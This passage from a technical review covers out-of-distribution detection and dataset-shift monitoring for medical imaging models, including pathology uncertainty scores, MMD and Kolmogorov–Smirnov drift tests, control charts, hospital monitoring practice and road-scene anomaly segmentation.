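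Flagging every slide from a new hospital would have been unnecessary for the lymph node model but justified for the oral cancer models.

Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, tested whether uncertainty scores could detect a model's wrong predictions on slides from another medical centre and on a cancer subtype that was scarce in training. The scores detected between 70% and 90% of the errors. Ensembles did best, closely followed by test-time augmentation, which compares a network's predictions on altered copies of an image. These percentages are meaningful only alongside the share of correct predictions flagged, because flagging 80% of all predictions at random would also catch about 80% of the errors.

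### Cancers from another organ

Thagaard and colleagues also gave their lymph node models two kinds of cancer that hadn't been in the training data. One was colon cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. It is an adenocarcinoma, a cancer of gland cells, like the breast cancers in the training set. The other was squamous cell carcinoma from the head and neck, which arises from a different type of cell. The results for an ensemble of five networks were:

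| Test patches | Accuracy | AUROC for finding the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, training hospitals | 90.1% | 0.839 |
| Breast cancer, new hospital | 94.3% | 0.823 |
| Colon cancer | 78.1% | 0.786 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 89.7% | not reported |

The ensemble's confidence didn't fall enough to match its lower accuracy on colon cancer. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 2.1% at the training hospitals and 7.5% on colon cancer.

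When Thagaard and colleagues treated squamous cell carcinoma as an unseen class, softmax reached an AUROC of 0.641 and the ensemble 0.732. Their FPR95s were 98% and 93%, close to the 95% that guessing would give. A network trained with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, did better, with an AUROC of 0.863 and an FPR95 of 48%, but it was less accurate on the ordinary task. The researchers concluded that laboratories shouldn't expect such methods to warn of new abnormalities.

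The missed warnings did little harm here. The model had only two labels, "normal" and "tumour", and it correctly labelled nine in ten patches of squamous cell carcinoma as "tumour". Colon cancer was more familiar by cell type, but the model made about twice as many errors on it. How different a cancer looks to a pathologist is therefore a poor guide to how badly a model will do on it. If the model had been built to name the type of cancer, all its answers on squamous cell carcinoma would have been wrong.

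### Lymphoma in a lymph node

Lymphoma, a cancer of the lymph tissue itself, is the strongest argument in pathology for flagging unfamiliar tissue even when the model's answer is correct. It appears in 1.6% of lymph node biopsies from breast cancer patients, according to studies cited by Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues. A model built to find breast cancer would be right to answer "no metastasis" for a node full of lymphoma, so a monitor that looks only for wrong answers would not flag it. The software would then not report the patient's second cancer.

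In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology* (2020), Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens proposed replacing an ensemble with a single network that takes less computation. An ensemble of ten networks processes every patch ten times, and a slide can have thousands of patches. Their network has one shared body and ten output branches, called heads, which they trained to specialise. One pass through the network produces ten predictions.

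The ten-headed network had an AUROC of 0.917 for telling lymphoma from ordinary lymph node tissue, compared with 0.868 for an ensemble of ten separate networks and 0.842 for a single ordinary network. Its FPR95 was 29% (confidence interval 12% to 46%), compared with 43% (24% to 63%) for the ensemble. The intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain, but matching an ensemble with a fraction of the computation would already be useful. According to Oh and colleagues, a 2023 study by Linmans, Elfwing and colleagues tested lymphoma again and added colon tissue in prostate biopsies.

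Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues also tested lymphoma, using an autoencoder. Bouman and Heskes had shown that autoencoders can reconstruct unfamiliar inputs perfectly. Unlike most autoencoders, this one reconstructs the features that a pathology foundation model called UNI computes for each patch, and it is trained together with a classifier that learns the diagnosis from the same compressed code. The slide's score is the average reconstruction error of its patches. For comparison, the researchers trained five existing slide classifiers and used the uncertainty of each one's answers as the score.

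| Training slides | Unfamiliar slides | Best of the five classifiers (AUROC) | Autoencoder (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node | Lymphoma in lymph nodes | 0.899 | 0.970 |
| Lymph node | Prostate | 0.969 | 0.992 |
| Prostate | Lymph node | 0.959 | 1.000 |
| Prostate | Prostate with artefacts | 0.771 | 0.999 |

These results are impressive but rest on only 26 lymphoma slides and 27 slides with artefacts. The unfamiliar slides also came from different collections than the familiar ones, so the detector may have responded partly to differences in staining or scanning. The 0.999 for artefacts is suspicious because artefacts covered less than a fifth of each slide and averaging dilutes their effect, so the rest of the tissue may have looked different too. However, a related version of the model did react to artefacts, giving its highest patch scores to the damaged areas in two example slides.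 Testing clean slides from the laboratory that supplied the damaged ones would show how much of the result was due to the artefacts themselves.

A heatmap of the patch scores could also show a pathologist where the problem is. *Benefits of spatial uncertainty aggregation for segmentation in digital pathology* says that such heatmaps help developers but are impractical for pathologists to check under time pressure.

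### Holding tissue types out of training

Oh and colleagues avoided the problem of different collections by taking the familiar and unfamiliar images from the same dataset. They used one public set of breast images with eight tumour types, four benign and four malignant, and one of colon images with nine tissue types. For the breast images, they trained classifiers on six types and treated the other two as unseen. They repeated this four times with different types left out. For the colon images, they left out three types at a time. They ran every split ten times and averaged the results.

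They tested stain and scanner changes separately, by using software to add blur, colour changes, scanning faults and artefacts to images of the familiar types. Here the detector's job was to find the images that the classifier got wrong. They argue against AUROC for comparing classifiers on this task because it depends on how accurate each classifier is. They used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) instead. Imagine handing images to a pathologist one by one, starting with the most suspicious, and plotting how many errors remain. If $A$ is the area under this curve,

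$$\text{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{random}}-A_{\text{score}}}{A_{\text{random}}-A_{\text{perfect}}}$$

A perfect score gives a PRR of 100%, and a random order gives 0%. A negative PRR means the score tends to put correct answers ahead of errors.

The table compares softmax with ViM, the score that combines features and logits. ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network, and ViT is a transformer, a newer design. Both were pretrained on other images before training on the tissue types.

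| Classifier | Accuracy, familiar images | Unseen tissue, AUROC: softmax | Unseen tissue, AUROC: ViM | Errors, PRR: softmax | Errors, PRR: ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, ResNet-50, everyday photographs | 44% | 0.649 | 0.486 | 22% | −7% |
| Breast, ResNet-50, pathology images | 97% | 0.794 | 0.864 | 34% | 37% |
| Breast, ViT, biomedical images and captions | 95% | 0.737 | 0.808 | 49% | 33% |
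| Colon, ViT, everyday photographs | 97% | 0.860 | 0.872 | 75% | 52% |

For the ResNet-50 on breast tissue, the AUROC for unseen types ranged from 0.49 to 0.86, but the lowest value came from a network that had barely learned its task. It classified 44% of familiar images correctly, compared with 73% for the same design without any pretraining. For the three versions pretrained on pathology images, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.86 across all single-network scores, so the choice of score and pretraining still matters a great deal.

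ViM was generally the best score for detecting unseen tissue, while softmax and the entropy of an ensemble's average prediction were best for detecting errors. No score was consistently best at both. Oh and colleagues think that unseen tissue shows up mainly in the features, and errors closer to the network's final output. They suggest using ViM and softmax together, which did about as well as or better than an ensemble of four networks and needs only one.

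Both halves of the experiment differ from what a laboratory would see. The artificial damage was severe enough to cut the accuracy of the second classifier in the table from 97% to 57%, while a real change of hospital did not reduce the accuracy of Thagaard and colleagues' model. The unseen types ranged from easy to hard to detect. In the colon set, fat and empty background look nothing like the other types, whereas muscle and the fibrous tissue around a tumour look much alike. An average over all of them is a poor guide to detection of a rare tumour that resembles a common one. The breast results are more relevant because each test left out one benign and one malignant tumour type. In OpenMIBOOD, too, detection was much worse when only the type of cancer changed.

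### Normal lung among the cancers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used whole slides to test TRUECAM, a system that sorts lung cancers into adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The unfamiliar slides showed normal lung tissue from near a tumour, and the system has no label for normal tissue.

TRUECAM changes how the network learns its features. An ordinary classifier can map very different images to nearly the same features, as happened with the cats and dogs in Li, Lu and colleagues' experiment. TRUECAM limits this by controlling the size of the network's weights, with the aim that for any two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ with features $h(x_1)$ and $h(x_2)$,

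$$L_1\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\le\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert\le L_2\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. The lower bound keeps different images apart, and the upper bound stops small changes in an image from having a large effect. The last layer is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain far from its training data. TRUECAM also discards patches that don't help to tell the two cancers apart, about two-thirds of the training patches. It needs one pass per patch, which made it five times as fast as a version of the Monte Carlo dropout method from Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*.

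The best slide score for this network turned out to be softmax, averaged over the patches:

$$S=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_k p(y=k\mid x_i)$$

It reached an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.910 for the uncertainty score, which is based on the 20 least uncertain patches. When the researchers replaced the network with one of two pathology foundation models, the uncertainty score did better, reaching 0.983 with UNI and 0.993 with CONCH. They picked the better score in each case after seeing the results, so these figures are slightly optimistic.

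Normal lung slides are the OOD class here, and OOD is the positive class. The first network found 92% of the normal slides at a threshold where 90% of the slides it flagged were normal. But the test contained 218 normal slides and only 189 cancer slides, so flagging every slide would have given a precision of 54%. At the setting that found 98% of the normal slides, the system also flagged 13.1% of the cancer slides. If 10 of every 1,000 slides were normal lung, that setting would flag about 10 normal slides and 130 cancer slides, a precision of 7%.

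The researchers also measured how undetected slides affect conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible labels instead of one. If new slides come from the same distribution as the old ones, the set contains the right label at least as often as the user specifies, here 95% of the time. With equal numbers of cancer and normal slides, the set contained the right label only 47.7% of the time, about half of 95%, as expected when neither label can be right for the normal half. With the detector set to find 98% of the normal slides, the figure rose to 93.1%.

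In another test, a network trained on one archive analysed slides from a second archive of the same two cancers. Rejecting the slides with the highest OOD scores improved accuracy on the rest. Any useful confidence score would do that, so the improvement doesn't show that TRUECAM detected the change of archive.

### What a laboratory receives

Surgeons often send several pieces of tissue from one patient, so a slide without any tumour could easily reach a cancer classifier. TRUECAM's test is realistic in that respect. But normal lung isn't really new to the network. It surrounds the tumour on many cancer slides, and each training patch gets the diagnosis of its whole slide, so the network learned from patches of normal lung labelled as cancer. The 218 slides were unusual because they contained no tumour. A laboratory that expects such slides could train the classifier with a third label,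 "no tumour", just as hospitals can train a network to recognise side views of the chest.

The unfamiliar set contained no small-cell lung cancer, no breast or colon cancer that had spread to the lung, and no slides from the wrong organ. These cases are harder to prepare for, and the first two are more dangerous because the patient has cancer and the software would identify it as the wrong type. If the normal tissue came from frozen sections and the cancers didn't, the detector could have used that difference in preparation to tell them apart. The researchers also trained and tested TRUECAM on slides from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong, but these included only the two cancers the model is trained to recognise, so they can't show how many alarms a day's unsorted slides would produce.

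Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *StaDis*, cover more of this range. They tested unseen tissue, rare cases and frozen sections, which laboratories prepare within minutes so that a surgeon can get an answer during an operation. Their method alters an image slightly and measures how far its features move:

$$s(x)=\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\rVert$$

where $\tilde x$ is the altered copy. The assumption is that features are more stable for familiar images. This requires no retraining, but it could fail when the alteration is one that engineers have taught the network to ignore, since the features might then stay put for unfamiliar tissue too.

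The method came first in 23 of 38 experiments and second in another 10. Its inventors also designed the benchmarks, and a count of wins doesn't show how many rare tumours a laboratory using the method would miss. Kahya and colleagues' tests on rare cancers address that more directly. For frozen sections, it would be more useful to test whether the flagged slides are the ones the model gets wrong. Freezing distorts the tissue but doesn't change the diagnosis, and a warning that the section is frozen doesn't help a surgeon waiting in the operating theatre.

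## Testing a stream of images for change

Statisticians monitor a population of images by comparing a recent batch with an earlier one, using a two-sample test. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) sets out the procedure that most of the medical studies below follow, and tests it on handwritten digits and small photographs.

### From two windows to an alarm

The hospital chooses a reference window, a set of images on which someone has checked the model, and compares it with a second window of recent images. The test measures how unlikely the difference between the two windows would be if both came from the same distribution.

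Comparing raw pixels works poorly because these tests lose power when each image consists of many thousands of numbers. Software therefore reduces each image to a short list of numbers, either a network's features or the model's own output probabilities. Researchers call the method that uses output probabilities black box shift detection because it needs no access to the model's internals.

For features, the usual measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity score, called a kernel, between two images with feature vectors $x$ and $x'$:

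$$\kappa(x,x')=e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/\sigma}$$

The score is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for very different ones, and $\sigma$ is usually the median distance between images. With $m$ images $x_i$ in the reference window and $n$ images $x'_i$ in the new one,

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\kappa(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\kappa(x'_i,x'_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,x'_j)$$

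This is the average similarity within the reference window, plus the average similarity within the new window, minus twice the average similarity between the windows. If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.58, the result is 0.06.

Whether 0.06 is large depends on the data, so the software works out what chance alone would produce. It mixes the images from both windows, deals them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the MMD again. After 999 such shuffles, of which $b$ gave a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

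$$p=\frac{b+1}{1000}$$

If nine shuffles reached 0.06, $p$ is 0.01. Most studies raise an alarm when $p$ is below 0.05.

A simpler test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, is often used for model outputs. It takes one output at a time and finds the largest gap between that output's cumulative distributions in the two windows. A classifier with 14 outputs has 14 chances of a false alarm, so the software reports a change only if at least one output has a p-value below 0.05/14, or about 0.0036.

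This output test did best overall in the experiments by Rabanser and colleagues. It detected 19% of their simulated shifts with 10 new images, 47% with 100, 65% with 500 and 79% with 10,000. With 500 images, it detected 82% of shifts that affected every image but 44% of those that affected one image in ten. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a detector for single outliers may work better when so few images are altered.

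### How large the windows must be

If a normally distributed score rises by 0.2 standard deviations after a change, its AUROC for a single image is only about 0.56. But with 500 images in each window, the formula given earlier for comparing two averages gives $z=0.2\sqrt{250}\approx 3.2$, which is more than enough to raise an alarm.

To have an 80% chance of an alarm at the 0.05 level, each window needs about

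$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{\delta^2}$$

images, where $\delta$ is the shift in standard deviations.

| Shift | AUROC for one image | Images needed in each window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.61 | about 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | about 400 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | about 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | about 6,300 |

Halving the shift quadruples the number of images needed to detect it. These figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if the hospital knows in advance which score will change. A real test has to search many features at once.

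The later study by Koch and colleagues shows how many images that search can require. They used 130,486 retinal photographs and a model that grades diabetic eye disease. Their best test was again a network trained to tell the two windows apart. With 500 images from each window for training and another 500 for checking the network, it detected a shift to lower-quality photographs every time. Even with 30,000 training images from each window, it detected only 79% of shifts to patients of one sex. A clinic taking 100 photographs a day would need ten months to collect 30,000 for the new window.

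That wait would do little harm, since the model found 66% of the women who needed referral and 66% of the men. A move to a clinic with only White patients would matter more, because the model found only 54% of the White patients who needed referral. White patients made up 11% of the dataset, and the test detected this shift every time after training on just 100 images from each window. A shift is easier to detect when patients who were rare in the reference data become the majority, and a model may also have learned less about those patients. This doesn't mean that harmful shifts will always be easy to detect.

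### COVID-19 at Trillium Health Partners

COVID-19 provided a natural experiment for detecting change in medical images. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, collected 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group with three sites in Mississauga, Canada. They ran a classifier for 14 findings and joined its outputs to the features of an autoencoder. To test for change, they computed the MMD between 500 X-rays from one 30-day period and 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the periods.

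The combined test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each with a delay. The classifier's average AUROC barely changed.

Some delay is unavoidable with windows of this kind, because when a fraction $f$ of the new window dates from after the change, the average moves by only $f\delta$. With a 0.2 shift and 500 images, $z$ is 1.6 when half the images in the window are changed, which is too low for an alarm. The hospitals also took fewer X-rays early in the pandemic, so the researchers lengthened the windows where necessary to include 500 images.

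The reference window moved forward in time as well. This lets the test detect the end of a wave, but it could miss a slow drift because it compares each window only with one from a few months earlier. With a fixed reference, the test would keep comparing new images with those used to validate the model.

The steady AUROC is weak evidence that the classifier was unaffected. AUROC doesn't depend on how common a disease is, and this one was an average over 14 findings. In other tests, Kore and colleagues found that results for single findings changed more than such averages. The correct answers came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and a new disease may change how radiologists write. The classifier may still have been unaffected, because it had no label for COVID-19 and "lung opacity" could be a correct answer for an infected lung.

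The pandemic was obvious without a statistical test, so the researchers also created subtler changes. They used windows of 4,000 images and replaced part of the new window with X-rays from one group of patients. Replacing 5% with patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but patients over 65 had to replace 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. Much of it may come from how common each group already was. Young adults rose from 6% of the patients to about 11%, while the over-65s rose from 62% to 73%. Measured in standard deviations, both are shifts of roughly 0.2. This doesn't explain why the test detected added inpatients more easily than added outpatients.

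A rise in male patients was harder to detect. With 4,000 images in each window, $p$ fell below 0.05 once X-rays of men replaced 40% of the new window. With 500 images, $p$ did not fall below 0.1 at any size of shift.

If half the patients were men initially, replacing 40% of the window with images of men raises their share to 70%. Counting the men in 100 patient records from each period would give a $z$ of about 2.9, enough to report the change at once. For anything the hospital already records, counting is faster and takes less work than testing images. The image test is useful for changes that nobody records, such as a new processing step inside the scanner.

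### What the delay means for a small hospital

The Trillium dataset contains about 130 X-rays a day, so a window of 4,000 takes about a month to fill. A hospital that takes 20 a day would need 200 days. Kore and colleagues point out that some scans, such as heart MRIs, are even rarer, and that a small institution may have to choose between frequent tests and sensitive ones.

The number of patients exposed is the same in both hospitals. If a change causes two extra errors per 100 X-rays, 80 extra errors will have occurred by the time 4,000 images have arrived, whether that takes one month or seven. But because the small hospital takes longer to fill the window, it is likely to change a scanner or a protocol again before the window is full. The test then compares the reference with a mixture of images from before and after the second change.

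Pooling images from several hospitals only helps with changes that affect all of them. If one hospital in ten gets a new scanner, the shift in the pooled images is a tenth as large, so the test needs 100 times as many images. Pooled images arrive ten times as fast, so the wait is ten times as long as when testing that hospital alone.

Better features help more. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, used networks trained without labels to match altered copies of the same image. These self-supervised networks keep details that aren't needed to classify disease. With 2,000 reference chest X-rays, tests on their features detected on average 85% of changes in the share of women from 250 new X-rays, and all of them from 1,000. The shifts weren't identical to those at Trillium, but the gap between 250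 images and 4,000 suggests that the autoencoder caused much of the delay there. A network trained only on everyday photographs worked about as well as one trained on medical images, so a small hospital wouldn't have to train its own.

### More disease or different images

An alarm is more useful if it also indicates what changed. When a disease becomes rarer but looks the same, as may have happened in part when the chest X-ray system moved to Phu Tho, engineers can often fix the model by rescaling its output probabilities. A new scanner may require retraining the model or using software to make the new images look like the old ones, and rescaling the outputs in that case can make the model worse.

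Roschewitz and colleagues found that tests on a model's outputs were better at detecting changes in disease frequency, while tests on the features of trained networks were better at detecting changes of scanner. They resampled chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs to change the frequency of disease, the sex of the patients or the mix of scanners and sources. With 250 mammography exams, the output test detected 25% of the scanner changes, and the feature tests detected at least 80%. For changes in disease frequency, the output test did much better than the feature tests, which found fewer than half even with 1,000 images.

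If either test raises an alarm, the software uses the model's outputs to estimate how common each class is in the new window. It then draws a new reference set with the same proportions and compares the features again. If the difference has gone, the cause was a change in disease frequency. If it remains, the images themselves have changed, and the software also repeats the output test. If the output difference disappears with the new reference set, disease frequency and the images both changed at once.

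With 500 new images, the method correctly identified 85% of the changes in disease frequency and 89% of the changes of scanner or source. With 1,000 images, it was right for 85% of the mixtures of the two kinds of change. It can't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, because both alter the images. The scanners and patients in these experiments were real, but the researchers chose the proportions and made each change complete before the window began. Such a change is easier for the method to identify than a gradual one.

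### Control charts for daily use

A test at the 0.05 level gives a false alarm one time in twenty. Running it every week produces two or three false alarms a year on average, and running it every day produces about 18. Control charts, the main tool of statistical process control, are designed for repeated checking.

Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at the FDA, adapted two such charts for medical images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*. They measure how closely each image's features point in the same direction as the average features of the training images, then average this similarity over each day. The simpler chart raises an alarm when the daily average is more than three standard deviations from its normal mean.

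The other chart, called CUSUM, adds up small deviations. For the daily average $x_i$, the normal mean $\mu_0$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, the sum that catches a fall in similarity is

$$S_i=\min(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-\mu_0+k)$$

A common choice is $k=\sigma/2$, with an alarm when $S_i$ falls below $-4\sigma$. On ordinary days $k$ moves the sum back towards zero, but several low days in a row move it further down. A second, matching sum is used to detect rises.

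If the daily average drops by one standard deviation and stays there, the CUSUM sum moves by half a standard deviation a day and crosses the limit after eight or nine days on average. The simpler chart has a 2.3% chance of an alarm each day after the drop, so it takes 44 days on average. But CUSUM also gives more false alarms. If daily averages are independent and normally distributed, it gives one about every five or six months, while the simpler chart gives one about once a year.

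Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. On day 31 they raised the share of images that were not chest X-rays from at most 1% to between 2% and 4%, and CUSUM raised an alarm the same day. In a similar simulation with wrongly oriented CT slices, CUSUM took two days to raise an alarm. It also reacted quickly when 3% to 5% of the chest X-rays came from children, but it had already given false alarms before that change.

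The first result is less useful than it looks because the same features could pick out single images that weren't chest X-rays, with 98% sensitivity and 99% specificity, so a hospital could reject them one at a time. The chart is more useful for detecting children, for whom single-image sensitivity and specificity were both about 85%. On a day with four children among 100 patients, a per-image detector would flag three of the children and 14 adults. Adding up the evidence over several days makes better use of such a weak signal. Zamzmi and colleagues warn that even then, staff can't tell from the alarm whether age, the hospital or the equipment caused it.

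### Alarms without harm

None of these methods measures whether the model has become worse. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects photographed from one side and tested it on the same objects photographed from the other side. The change set off an alarm, but accuracy didn't suffer. They also got an alarm when they compared the official training and test sets of a famous collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in one set leaned slightly to the right.

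Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, published on 7 October 2026, constructed a change that is harmless by design. Their two chest X-ray classifiers compute 1,024 features $h$ for each image and turn them into outputs with a single matrix $W$ and a constant $b$:

$$z=Wh+b$$

The matrix responds to only a few of the directions in which the features can move. If $\delta$ is a movement in one of the others, then $W\delta=0$ and

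$$W(h+\delta)+b=Wh+b$$

In these classifiers, the features can change along 1,013 of their 1,024 dimensions without changing any output. The researchers moved the features of all the new images along such a direction, by three different amounts for each classifier, and ran an MMD test with 200 images in each window. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six cases and the output monitor in none.

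Both monitors were correct, since the features had changed while the outputs stayed the same. But a hospital that treated the feature alarms as a sign of failing diagnoses would have switched off a model that was still giving the same answers.

A real scanner would not shift the features so neatly, so Badea and colleagues also altered the images in 30 ways, using ten kinds of change, such as blur, noise and rotation, at three strengths each. Across both classifiers, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, each gave one or two false alarms in 30 tests. In a typical case, about 87% of the shift in the features was in directions that do not affect the outputs.

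They then examined whether the size of a signal predicts the size of the damage. Their main measure of damage was the rise in the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability of a finding and the truth (1 if present, 0 if not). The average change in the output probabilities predicted this rise with an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for always guessing the average rise. The feature signals did no better than that guess. When the researchers measured damage as a loss of AUROC instead, feature MMD had 43% less error than guessing the average loss, while the change in probabilities had 63% more. A hospital would have to decide which kind of damage matters more to it before choosing a monitor.

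The study has two serious limits. Software produced all the changes, so the 97% and 52% may not apply to real changes of scanner or patients. Also, the study's plan required each classifier to reach an average AUROC of at least 0.75 on the new images, but the two reached only 0.733 and 0.714. The researchers kept them anyway, reported the shortfall and narrowed their claims.

The result with unchanged outputs follows from the algebra and doesn't depend on how good the classifier is. Badea and colleagues repeated the work with two other classifiers that did pass 0.75, and again the feature monitor reacted to all six harmless changes and the output monitor to none. In six further cases, they shifted these classifiers' outputs on purpose and found the opposite failure. The feature monitor missed all six shifts, while the output monitor caught the four larger ones. The findings about damage need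 testing on better models and real changes before anyone relies on them.

Either kind of alarm is therefore best used as a reason to check. After a feature alarm, staff can look for new settings, software or equipment. After an output alarm, a radiologist should read some of the recent images. To choose them, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a network to tell the two windows apart and using it to rank the new images by how clearly they belong to the new window. If the model does well on the top-ranked images, the change is probably harmless. In their experiments, this check took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labelled images than the windows contained.

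### Monitors running in hospitals

The Mayo Clinic in the United States runs 17 of its own imaging algorithms, more than 10,000 times a week in total. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how its staff monitor them. Software sends an alert when an algorithm crashes. Every week, staff look at control charts of how often each algorithm ran and use Kolmogorov–Smirnov and similar tests to compare scanner settings and patient characteristics with earlier data. Another alert goes out when a scanner model appears for the first time, a check that requires one image instead of 500.

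The problems Cook and colleagues report are more mundane than those in the simulations. The weekly count for one algorithm, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, fell to zero because someone had renamed a type of MRI scan and the images no longer reached the software. A prostate algorithm stopped running after a change to the computer systems. Simple counts revealed both failures, whereas a test on image features would have had no images to compare. These reports don't show that drift in the images is rare, though, because accuracy is harder to track than crashes. Staff learn of poor outputs mainly when users complain about them or correct them.

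In 2024, 58.1% of American hospitals in a national sample monitored their AI after installation, but most of those had no continuous check for drift, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review from October 2026. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes the usual practice as informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm. The American College of Radiology now offers a monitoring service called Assess-AI and a quality programme for hospitals that use imaging AI, according to *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (2026).

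Regulators place the main duty of monitoring on manufacturers. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has made its monitoring rules stricter, and American policy has moved the same way, with principles for good machine learning practice and plans that set out changes to a device in advance. Koch and colleagues explain that the purpose of monitoring is to show that a device still performs as it did in validation. A two-sample test on unlabelled images can't show that by itself, but manufacturers can use it to decide when to collect new diagnoses and measure performance again.

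Labelled checks are needed most where no radiologist sees the image. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) discusses software in the United Kingdom that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist. It argues that reports of harm are not enough, because people report few problems with medical devices, and proposes that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software called normal. If the share of wrong "normal" reports doubled from 1% to 2%, radiologists would have to read about 800 X-rays to have an 80% chance of noticing.

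## Marking unknown obstacles in road images

A driving system has to locate unknown objects because it should brake for a crate in the car's lane but not for one on the pavement. Researchers therefore build detectors that mark the object's pixels, a task called anomaly segmentation. They usually take a segmentation network trained on the 19 Cityscapes classes and compute an OOD score for every pixel.

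Most papers report average precision (AP) and FPR95. AP is the area under the precision–recall curve for the unknown pixels. OOD is the positive class here, so FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged.

### Uncertain pixels and pasted objects

The earliest methods applied softmax and similar scores to each pixel, and they did badly. On one set of road obstacles, Shoeb and colleagues list an average precision of 15.7% for softmax and 1.1% for an ensemble. One reason they give is that a network can also be unsure about ordinary pixels. It might give a pixel on the edge between road and pavement 50% for each class, which would make the pixel's softmax score resemble that of an unknown object.

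Outlier exposure helps a great deal. For street scenes, engineers usually cut the outliers from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and paste them into Cityscapes images. When Shoeb and colleagues did this with DINOv2, a vision foundation model, AP on the same obstacles rose from 42.7% to 81.5% and FPR95 fell from 4.3% to 1.0%, but segmentation of the known classes got worse by about two percentage points. They also worry that networks may overfit to the kinds of object pasted in.

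### Rejecting a pixel from every class

Many newer methods build on Mask2Former, a network that proposes regions of the image, called masks, and classifies each region as a whole. For each pixel it adds up the support for class $k$ from all $N$ masks:

$$q_k=\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(k)\,m_i$$

Here $m_i$ is how strongly mask $i$ covers the pixel, and $p_i(k)$ is the probability that the mask shows class $k$. Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, call a pixel an outlier when all known classes reject it:

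$$s_{\text{RbA}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{19}\tanh(q_k)$$

Softmax probabilities must sum to one, but the $q_k$ don't have to, so they can all be low for the same pixel. A road pixel with $q=0.95$ for "road" and zero for the other classes scores −0.74. A pixel on a crate, with 0.10 for "road" and 0.05 for "car", scores −0.15, which marks it as more unusual. The pixel on the edge of the pavement, with 0.5 for each of two classes, scores −0.92 and correctly counts as familiar.

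Mask2Anomaly uses the same kind of network and trains it to separate the masks of known objects from the masks of pasted ones. Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues report that training RbA with outliers does not harm segmentation of the known classes, but Shoeb and colleagues measured a loss of 2.5 points when they tried it.

### Likelihood ratios

Mask-based methods can miss small objects or flag a whole region by mistake, according to Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They return to single pixels and ask how much likelier a pixel's features $x$ are for an unknown object than for a known one. If both kinds are equally common in training, Bayes' rule gives

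$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}=\frac{P(\text{unknown}\mid x)}{1-P(\text{unknown}\mid x)}$$

A small classifier that distinguishes pasted pixels from ordinary ones can therefore supply the ratio. If it outputs a probability of 0.9, the ratio is 9.

Such a classifier can be very confident about features unlike any in its training data. To prevent this, the researchers have it output amounts of evidence for "unknown" ($e_{\text{out}}$) and "known" ($e_{\text{in}}$), and use the score $(e_{\text{out}}+1)/(e_{\text{in}}+1)$. Evidence of 99 for "unknown" and 0 for "known" gives a score of 100, while almost no evidence for either gives a score near 1. On real road obstacles, this change cut FPR95 from 6.6% to 1.2%. The segmentation network's weights stay fixed, so it labels known objects as well as before.

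### Staged, pasted and collected images

The test sets differ in how natural they are. Lost and Found contains real objects on German streets, with 37 types of obstacle in 13 street scenes. The camera, lighting and region match Cityscapes, so there is little covariate shift. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) notes that the original set includes children and bicycles, which a Cityscapes network is already trained to recognize. A filtered version, NoKnown, has 1,043 test images.

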